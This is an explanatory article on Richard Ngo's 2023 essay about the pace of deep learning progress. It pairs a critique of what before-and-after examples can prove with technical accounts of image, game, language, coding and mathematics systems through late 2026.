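# Richard Ngo's "Visualizing the Deep Learning Revolution" (2023): its examples and its argument about the pace of AI progress

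## What the essay claims and how it has been used

*Visualizing the Deep Learning Revolution* (2023) is an essay by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, about how fast artificial intelligence had improved over the previous decade. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to do a task by adjusting their parameters using data. Ngo compared early and later results in vision, games, language and science, and drew conclusions about what had caused the change and how few people had expected it. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, has assigned the essay in several of its free online courses on AI safety. This account of Ngo's argument relies on published descriptions of the essay, the fullest of which is a machine-written abstract, and on one reader's notes.

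Ngo had worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. He later told Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that the most notable thing about DeepMind in those years was how little work it did on language. Its leaders thought that a system needed data from acting in an environment to become intelligent. Ngo's claim that few people had predicted the pace of progress may be based partly on what he saw at this leading lab.

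He left DeepMind, spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, and joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on governance and forecasting. He also designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* credits him with originally designing its alignment course. He resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. He told colleagues in a message that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would do good in the long term, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He has worked independently since. MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors, lists his subject as multi-agent intelligence, which covers how smaller agents combine into larger ones and how the larger ones then change what the smaller ones value. He also writes fiction, and in December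 2025 he published a collection of 22 stories, which he announced in *Book Announcement: The Gentle Romance*.

### Networks, compute and benchmarks

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

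Before training, the parameters have random values and the output is useless. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the error. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more examples, often millions or more. Nobody writes rules for telling a cat from a dog. Whatever rules the finished network follows lie in its parameter values, where people cannot easily read them. This is why engineers can build a working network without a theory of why it works.

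A small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels might have 784 inputs, a middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. It would have 79,510 parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per example, two to compute the output and four to work out the adjustments. Ten passes through 60,000 images therefore require about 290 billion operations, known as the training compute, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a fraction of a second. An engineer with a bigger budget can enlarge the network or train it on more examples. Researchers use the term "scaling" for increasing training compute, data and model size while keeping the basic method much the same.

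Finding out whether the larger network is better requires a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. For the digit reader, it might be 10,000 images that the engineer held back from training, scored by the share of correct answers. Because the tasks stay the same, results from different years can be compared. But scores have a maximum, and improvements near it look deceptively small. Going from 90 to 99 per cent, for example, removes nine errors out of ten.

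### What Ngo claimed

Ngo began from the claim that AI abilities had jumped within about ten years in all four areas he covered. Image generators went from basic shapes to photorealistic pictures, game-playing systems from Atari to strategy games that need long-term planning, and language models from barely producing a sentence to reasoning and writing computer code. In science, AI systems made advances in protein structure and mathematics. He thought it had become hard to name tasks that AI could not do. Researchers also had trouble tracking progress because their benchmarks were soon solved.

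Ngo attributed the jump in AI capabilities mainly to the scaling of a few simple algorithms, and denied that a deeper scientific understanding of deep learning had driven it. He wrote that the compute used in leading systems grew by a factor of millions over the decade. He also allowed for other causes, and for image generation he listed new kinds of algorithm alongside bigger models and more data.

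Ngo had made a similar case in March 2022, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that neural networks had been there all along, getting more powerful for some 70 years as people gave them more compute and made relatively few big changes to the algorithms, even though people often describe the history of AI as a series of paradigm shifts. But he felt very uncertain about how much algorithmic progress would be needed for scaling to continue.

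Ngo's third and last claim is that most experts failed to anticipate the pace of progress, and that many of those who did also warn of existential risk from AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. Ngo gave Filan much the same definition and admitted that it was imprecise. He used "generality" to mean some mixture of coping with many environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months instead of hours.

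Ngo's own expectations in 2022 were moderate. He deferred to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As he recalled, the forecast's median date for AGI was around 2045 or 2050. He told Hsu that he revised his view around the arrival of GPT-4 (an OpenAI language model released in 2023) and later reasoning models, and began to talk of things getting "pretty crazy within a decade".

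### What before-and-after examples can prove

Ngo puts old results next to new ones so that readers can see the difference. He writes that vision and games have "more limited real-world applications", but he included them because they make the pace of progress easy to see. This choice makes sense, because a reader new to the field learns almost nothing from a score rising from 71 to 88 without knowing which tasks the test contains and what a score of 50 would look like. The same reader can compare two pictures of a face at a glance. Examples also make it easier to compare progress across fields, since points on an image test can't be added to points on a chess rating.

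One sound example is enough to show that AI can now do something it could not do before, but a more general claim is harder to support with examples. Suppose there are a hundred tasks that people would like computers to do. Whether AI had leapt ahead on ninety of them in a decade or on only ten, a writer could fill the same essay with the same ten astonishing pairs. A reader could conclude that AI had leapt ahead on at least ten tasks, but could not tell whether the total was ten or ninety.

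The same thing can happen within a single example. If a system produces a good picture on one attempt in fifty, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one good picture. A reader who sees only that picture can't tell whether it came from this system or from one that succeeds every time. A benchmark that counts every attempt would show the difference.

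How much this weakens Ngo's case depends on who picked the task, and when. Computer scientists had named the board game Go as a hard problem decades before a program beat the best players, and biologists had done the same with protein structure. Because these goals were set in advance, reaching them is better evidence than a demonstration chosen afterwards from a batch. Ngo's case is also stronger because the four areas have little in common, so a lucky run in one would not explain the others. He also included more modest results, such as a coding system that placed around the middle of the field in programming contests, and noted that language models could write plans but had limited ability to carry them out.

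In his interview with Filan, Ngo listed cases of people who thought a technology was far off when it was close. By his account, the Wright brothers thought the aeroplane was fifty years away only about two years before they flew one. He then called his list "a little bit cherry-picked" and gave examples of the opposite mistake. Fifty years ago, he said, people were wildly overconfident about rockets and nuclear power, and ran into obstacles they had not foreseen. He said the conflicting examples left him "pretty uncertain".

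Even a fair sample of examples would not show what caused the progress. Compute, data, the number of researchers and the number of useful techniques all grew during the decade, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require training the same design at several sizes, or running an old algorithm with recent amounts of compute and a new algorithm with earlier amounts, and comparing the results.

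Predicting the future from two points is harder still. A quantity with no upper limit might stand at 10 in 2013 and at 80 in 2023. If it grows by equal amounts each year, it reaches 101 in 2026. If it grows by equal percentages, it reaches about 149. If it follows an S-shaped curve that has begun to flatten, it may level off in the mid-eighties. All three curves fit both points, so judging which is more likely requires measurements from the years between or some understanding of what drives the growth. Ngo seems to hold a version of this view. When Hsu suggested that more scale might suddenly remove the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, Ngo replied that this would not surprise him, but that he saw no reason to expect it with the next tenfold increase in compute rather than a later one. He thought that robustness, such as the ability to run a company while clever people try to cheat it,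 was taking longer to achieve than people had expected.

The claim about forecasters appeals instead to their track records. This has some merit, because if someone's general picture of how AI develops gave the right answer to a question most experts got wrong, that picture deserves consideration on related questions. But in a large enough group of forecasters, a few will be right by luck, and people tend to notice them only afterwards. Someone could also forecast the pace of progress correctly and still be wrong about the danger of AGI, which depends on other things too, such as whether people can give such systems the aims they intend and correct them when they go wrong.

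### Use in teaching

In BlueDot Impact's 2023 alignment course, *Unit 1: Artificial General Intelligence* listed the essay first among nine core readings, ahead of Ngo's own longer report on AGI safety. Newcomers therefore read the evidence of rapid progress before any of the arguments about risk. In the later version of the course, *Unit 1: AI and the years ahead* placed the essay after two explainers on neural networks and an introduction to language models, and directly before a piece on why people build AI systems. This order is probably better for beginners, because they learn what is being scaled before they read that scale caused the progress.

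BlueDot Impact also used the essay to teach subjects other than alignment. It was the second core reading in *Unit 1: Today's AI systems* of a course on the economics of AI, whose readings also included a study comparing AI agents with human experts on AI research work. It was the first reading in *Unit 3: AI Safety Ethics and Governance Background*, an optional background unit in a course on cooperative AI.

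Outside BlueDot, an open casebook for policy students, *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, introduces the essay as showing dramatic recent gains in many applications. It asks students to imagine the improvements continuing for another few years and consider "what will these systems be capable of then?" This is a good discussion question, but pairs of examples are poorly suited to answering it, and students who take it seriously will soon want trend data.

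One participant in the alignment course, a machine learning researcher who had just finished a doctorate, wrote up the first week in a blog post, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, in December 2024. Two sentences of the post discuss Ngo's essay. The participant took from it that scaling up compute had produced large jumps in AI, and that the progress of 2022 had pushed the main companies to look seriously at AGI safety. The participant wrote that the essay "demonstrates" the effect of compute, accepting a causal claim that the essay's pictures alone cannot support. The participant considered the essay part of the week's gentle start, and was shaken instead by the next reading, on how much money and economic power AI companies stand to gain.

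BlueDot Impact seems to have stopped assigning the essay. It marks the 2023 alignment course as an old curriculum, and its summer 2026 course list no longer includes the alignment, economics or cooperative AI courses. Most newcomers now begin with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course. Ngo's essay would fit best in that course's *Unit 2: Drivers of AI Progress*, but in early 2026 it was not among the unit's readings on technical trends, on whether progress will accelerate, or on an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. BlueDot assigned pieces on training costs, the state of scaling and a "new Moore's Law" for AI agents. Judging by their titles, these focus more on measured trends than on striking pairs of examples. BlueDot has since rearranged the course, and the newer outline lists topics without readings, so the essay may yet be included.

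## Progress in images, video and games

Ngo's examples from vision include image recognition, in which AI systems had surpassed people on many datasets by 2023. His more vivid examples are of image generation. Much of the progress there came from two of the algorithms he lists, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

### How a network learns to make pictures

When a program trains a network to label images, it compares each output with a right answer. A network that makes new faces has no right answer to aim for, because no single face is the correct one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, got around this by training two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training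 data and not from the generator. The two networks share one objective:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, V drops to −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator can't lower V below this value against the best possible discriminator, and that it reaches this value only when its images have exactly the same distribution as the training data.

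The training program alternates between the two networks. It first adjusts the discriminator to better separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. Then it generates new images, works back through the discriminator to find which changes would make them score as more real, and adjusts the generator accordingly. The generator never receives a real image, so all its information about the training data comes through the discriminator.

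This causes trouble early in training, when generated images are so bad that D(G(z)) is close to zero. The term log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues had it maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same solution but gives a much stronger early signal. A generator can also collapse, producing the same image from many different random inputs. Their proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it does not guarantee that a real network will succeed. Their first results were handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs, and they claimed only that these were competitive with the better existing methods. They printed random samples instead of picking the best, which avoids the selection bias in many displays of AI pictures.

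Diffusion models do without the contest. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took an existing idea that nobody had yet made work for high-quality images. Their program gradually buries a training picture x₀ in random noise over 1,000 steps. At step t the result is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With their settings, the weight on the original picture is about 0.28 halfway through and 0.006 at the end. A network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The training program minimises the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise, which it knows because it added the noise itself. So the problem of making pictures becomes one with right answers.

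To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this process for 1,000 steps. The early steps set the broad layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

Ho and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Their method scored 3.17, against 3.26 for the best comparable adversarial network. It scored 13.51 when they used the standard objective instead of their simplified one, so much of the gain came from changing the formula and not from a bigger model. Soon afterwards, Dhariwal and Nichol obtained better images from diffusion than from adversarial networks, according to *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models*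 (2022).

### Pictures from a written prompt

To draw what a user asks for, a model also needs a link between words and images. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, used a model called CLIP for this. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and they are trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. The first version was trained on 400 million such pairs. DALL-E 2 steers the removal of noise towards images whose CLIP output is close to that of the prompt.

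Google's Imagen followed in May, using a language model trained only on text instead of CLIP. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reported that enlarging this language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the part that generates them. Human raters found that Imagen's pictures matched their captions about as well as the real photographs in COCO, a standard collection of captioned images.

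That result does not show that the problem is solved, because captions of ordinary photographs mostly describe ordinary scenes. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) that DALL-E 2 often mixed up which object had which colour, even with just two cubes, and struggled to write legible text. They suspected that CLIP does not record which property belongs to which object. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reported that the system also sometimes applied one property to several unrelated objects.

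Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, measured a related weakness. They chose 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping", and wrote five simple prompts for each by pairing objects or characters at random. They kept the first 18 images that DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and asked 169 people to select the ones that matched the prompt. On average, people selected only 22 per cent. The rate was 17 per cent for physical relations and 28 per cent for relations in which a person, animal or robot acts.

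The differences between prompts are more informative than the average. People accepted 87 per cent of the images for a child touching a bowl, but 11 per cent for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it probably succeeded because it had seen many similar pictures, not because it understood "in" or "on". This would not be apparent from the picture of a spoon in a cup alone.

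Three years later, in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 model, on much the same prompts. They had to reword a third of them to satisfy the model's content rules. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", average agreement rose from below 40 per cent to above 80. But it did significantly worse when the researchers swapped the roles, asking for a rabbit chasing a tiger instead of a tiger chasing a rabbit. It also had trouble with most combinations of two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

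Fu and colleagues suggested that the unusual prompts were harder because the training data contained few such scenes. Their evidence is weak, since the correlation between how likely a sentence was and how well the picture matched was only 0.09. The improvement on plain relations is well supported, though, and came within a few years.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated this test on the leading image generators of late 2026, so it is unclear how often those still fail. Some systems still had this weakness in March 2026. The method in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) is designed to draw rare combinations, but it still sometimes gives a property to the wrong object because it relies on CLIP to read the prompt. This method is not one of the leading systems, and models that read prompts in other ways may do better.

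### Video

One reader's notes on the essay list Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as the example for video. Sora appeared in 2024 and the essay in 2023, so either Ngo revised the essay or the reader added the example.

Video is harder than still images because people and objects have to stay the same from one frame to the next, and a four-minute video at 24 frames a second has 5,760 frames. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, gave about an 80 per cent chance that by the end of the year an AI could turn one paragraph into a four-minute video with at least two characters, a roughly coherent plot and no glaring visual faults. By 13 August this was close but not clearly done. Several start-ups seemed to offer such videos, but the best specific examples found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry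 had also not appeared, though the blogger would not have been very surprised to see one by December.

### Games, from Atari to Diplomacy

Most of Ngo's game examples use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The earliest is the Atari system that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, it output a number, Q, that estimated the total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually took the action with the highest Q but sometimes took a random one to explore.

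After each action, the program could check its estimate against what happened. If an action earned reward r and led to a new screen s′, the estimate should have been close to

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Training moved Q towards this target. Successive screens look very much alike, which makes learning unstable, so the program stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

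The researchers trained a separate network for each of seven games, on 10 million frames each, with the same design and almost identical settings. They compared each network's average score with the median score of an expert player after about two hours on that game.

| Game | Atari system | Expert player |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
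| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

It won at three games that mostly reward quick reactions, and did worst at games that, as Mnih and colleagues noted, require a long-term strategy. A 2015 version passed human level on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), but games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained difficult. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that success on a set of 57 games followed in 2020.

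Go is a much deeper game, but it has clear rules and a program can play it against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random play, with no human games to learn from. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore 1,600 continuations, and the move it rates highest is usually better than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to match the search's ratings and the game's eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

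After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

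Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, and each sees only part of it. A game requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months, mostly by playing against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. This took about 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or about 99 per cent excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned.

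The match used a restricted version of the game. Both sides chose from 17 of the 117 characters, and OpenAI Five used hand-written rules to buy equipment. It also received the state of the game as numbers, while human players have to look around the map. Public games gave people a chance to find weaknesses, and 29 teams won a total of 42 games against it.

Minecraft has no fixed goal or score, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, began with imitation. The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network was about 91 per cent accurate for key presses. They used it to label 70,000 hours of online video,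 then trained a second network on that video to predict a player's next action from earlier frames alone.

They then trained a smaller version further on videos of the early game, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each item on the way to making a diamond pickaxe. This last stage took about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or nearly 25 years of play. The system made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games, compared with 12 per cent for human players with the same goal. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games, compared with 57 per cent for people. A network trained without the videos earned almost no reward, because random key presses almost never cut down a tree.

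Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, a program they built from a language model and a planner. They trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from online games. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks moves for Cicero and its partner. The language model writes a message to fit those moves, and filters discard messages that are nonsense or would give away too much. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once.

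### How far success at games carries over

The usual objection to such examples is that games have clear rules, a score and unlimited practice, while most work has none of these. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because Go is easy to simulate and every game ends with a winner. A program learning to run a hospital ward could not make millions of attempts, and people would disagree about how to score them. Even in games, researchers often had to provide the reward themselves. Berner and colleagues found that rewarding OpenAI Five only for winning was not enough, and added rewards for things like collecting resources.

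Bakhtin and colleagues give a more precise reason for caution. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, suitable forms of self-play lead towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold once cooperation matters, however much compute is available. A system trained only with copies of itself may develop habits that baffle human partners. Cicero's training therefore penalised its planner for straying too far from how people play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) were also careful about where their method might go next, and wrote of "other structured problems" such as protein folding.

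The victories at Go and Dota 2 are good evidence about tasks that a computer can simulate and score, but much weaker evidence about other work. The Minecraft and Diplomacy results are better evidence about other work, because the researchers replaced some of the practice with records of human behaviour. But each of these systems could play only the game its makers had built it for. The Atari networks were even narrower, since one trained on *Pong* could not play *Breakout* well.

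By 2026 general-purpose models had started to finish video games without special training for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer Anthropic model, Fable, completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence estimated was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. This answers part of the objection, because neither model had millions of practice games. But people have written a great deal about Pokémon online, so the models had probably read about the games before playing them.

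A newer game is a better test of learning from play. The same author had given a 20 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would play *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game, as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice. By mid-August no system had come close. Agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting. They had probably practised for less than 50 hours, but the author doubted that more practice would have brought them to the top player's level.

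## Progress in language, code and science

Each system that beat people at a game could play only that game. Language models also learn a single task, predicting the next word of a text, but doing it well draws on knowledge of almost everything people write about.

### From predicting letters to GPT-4

A language model takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. A token is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

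P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

For each token in the training text, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. The error is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training reduces this error by shifting probability towards what people wrote. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. To write something new, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

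Much of the early improvement comes from spelling and grammar. After that, the error falls only if the parameters also capture something about the subject. A network can't reliably give a high probability to the right word after "The capital of Mongolia is" unless it has stored the answer in some form.

Ngo's starting point for language is 2011, when systems could barely put a sentence together. Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton built one of the best of that year, which they described in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It predicted one character at a time. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, h, as its memory of the text, and updates it after each character x:

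hₜ = tanh(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

In their version, the weights W also changed with the current character. The memory held 1,500 numbers, and the network had 4.9 million parameters. After five days of training on eight graphics chips, it produced mostly real words and could close a bracket it had opened, but the text was nonsense. The network continued "The meaning of life is" with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", which was the most intriguing result from fewer than ten attempts.

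Such a network has to fit everything it retains about a text into that one list of numbers. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, removes this bottleneck. At each position, it calculates how relevant every earlier position is and averages the information stored at those positions, weighted by relevance. A name from a thousand words back is as easy to reach as the previous word. Training can also process all the positions in a passage at once, which makes much better use of modern chips.

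OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is a transformer with 175 billion parameters, about 36,000 times as many as the 2011 network. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, nearly five times as many as OpenAI Five needed for Dota 2. People who had to judge whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Its performance was uneven even within arithmetic, where it got every two-digit addition right but only about 9 per cent of five-digit ones.

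GPT-4 followed in 2023, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. The company's technical report placed it in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and its predecessor in the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), pointed out that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62 per cent of first-time candidates, a much lower ranking but still a large improvement in one generation.

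Ngo also wrote that GPT-4 correctly answered a variety of common-sense questions. The HellaSwag benchmark tests this ability by describing an everyday scene and offering four ways it might continue. Its makers picked wrong endings that fooled the models of 2019, which got fewer than half the questions right, while people got about 96 per cent. GPT-3 scored 79 per cent. By the time Ngo wrote, GPT-4 had scored 95, too close to the human score for the benchmark to distinguish the best model from people.

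Ngo was more cautious about how well language models could carry out the plans they wrote. The models also struggled to write plans that had to follow strict rules. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on puzzles such as restacking blocks with a fixed set of moves, and about 12 per cent of its plans worked.

Carrying out a plan is harder because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't fix its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says this is probably why coding agents seemed to become useful so suddenly in late 2025. More data and compute had made each step a little more reliable, until handing over a well-specified project became quicker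 than doing it oneself.

### Code, from single functions to days of work

Code is text too, so OpenAI trained GPT models further on public programs to make Codex. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on 164 short problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using automatic tests to check each program. Codex solved 29 per cent with one attempt at each problem, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each, Codex wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 70 per cent of the problems. GitHub Copilot used a version of Codex to suggest the next lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer had to judge which suggestions were good.

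DeepMind's AlphaCode made that selection automatically. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, tested it on programming contest problems, which come with a long description and a few example inputs and outputs. For each problem, the language model wrote up to a million different programs. The system ran them on the examples and discarded the ones that failed, about 99 per cent of them. This could still leave thousands of programs, and the researchers allowed only ten submissions. So a second model generated new inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, because correct programs always give the same outputs and wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

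AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3 per cent across ten past contests with more than 5,000 entrants each. That is slightly below the middle, about 2,715th place in a field of 5,000, but it was a respectable result because the entrants were mostly keen programmers.

This limit no longer holds. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

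Contest problems take a few hours at most, while professional projects last for days or longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and times them. It then fits a curve for each model, giving the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

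The model's time horizon, H, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, H describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of that length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

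*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The human times come from people new to the project, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth as long.

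Models can do far more on some software projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher at an AI safety lab gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low and he sometimes had to remind them to keep going.

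The process he describes resembles AlphaCode's filter. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat, which corrects most bad decisions. On a research task that depended more on having good ideas, the same setup made only a few days' progress, or slightly over a week's. So Ngo's reservation about carrying out plans no longer applies to software that is easy to check, but it still applies to some extent elsewhere.

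### Mathematics and protein structure

Ngo's example for mathematics was Minerva, a Google language model further trained on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested it on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems on which the previous best score was 6.9 per cent. Minerva scored 33.6 per cent with one attempt per problem. When the researchers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, it scored 50.3 per cent, well above what forecasters had expected by then. But the scoring checked only final answers, and the researchers found that some correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

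By late 2024 leading models scored around 95 per cent on MATH, and attention moved to the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six harder problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level, but none solved the sixth problem. Planned Obsolescence reported that several systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 contest.

These problems have known solutions, unlike those of research mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general language model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (the unit distance problem). According to Wiblin, the model worked without mathematical software and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it.

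The Riemann hypothesis is a much-studied 1859 conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the value given by a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which rules out Minerva's fault of reaching a right answer by a wrong route. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification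 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

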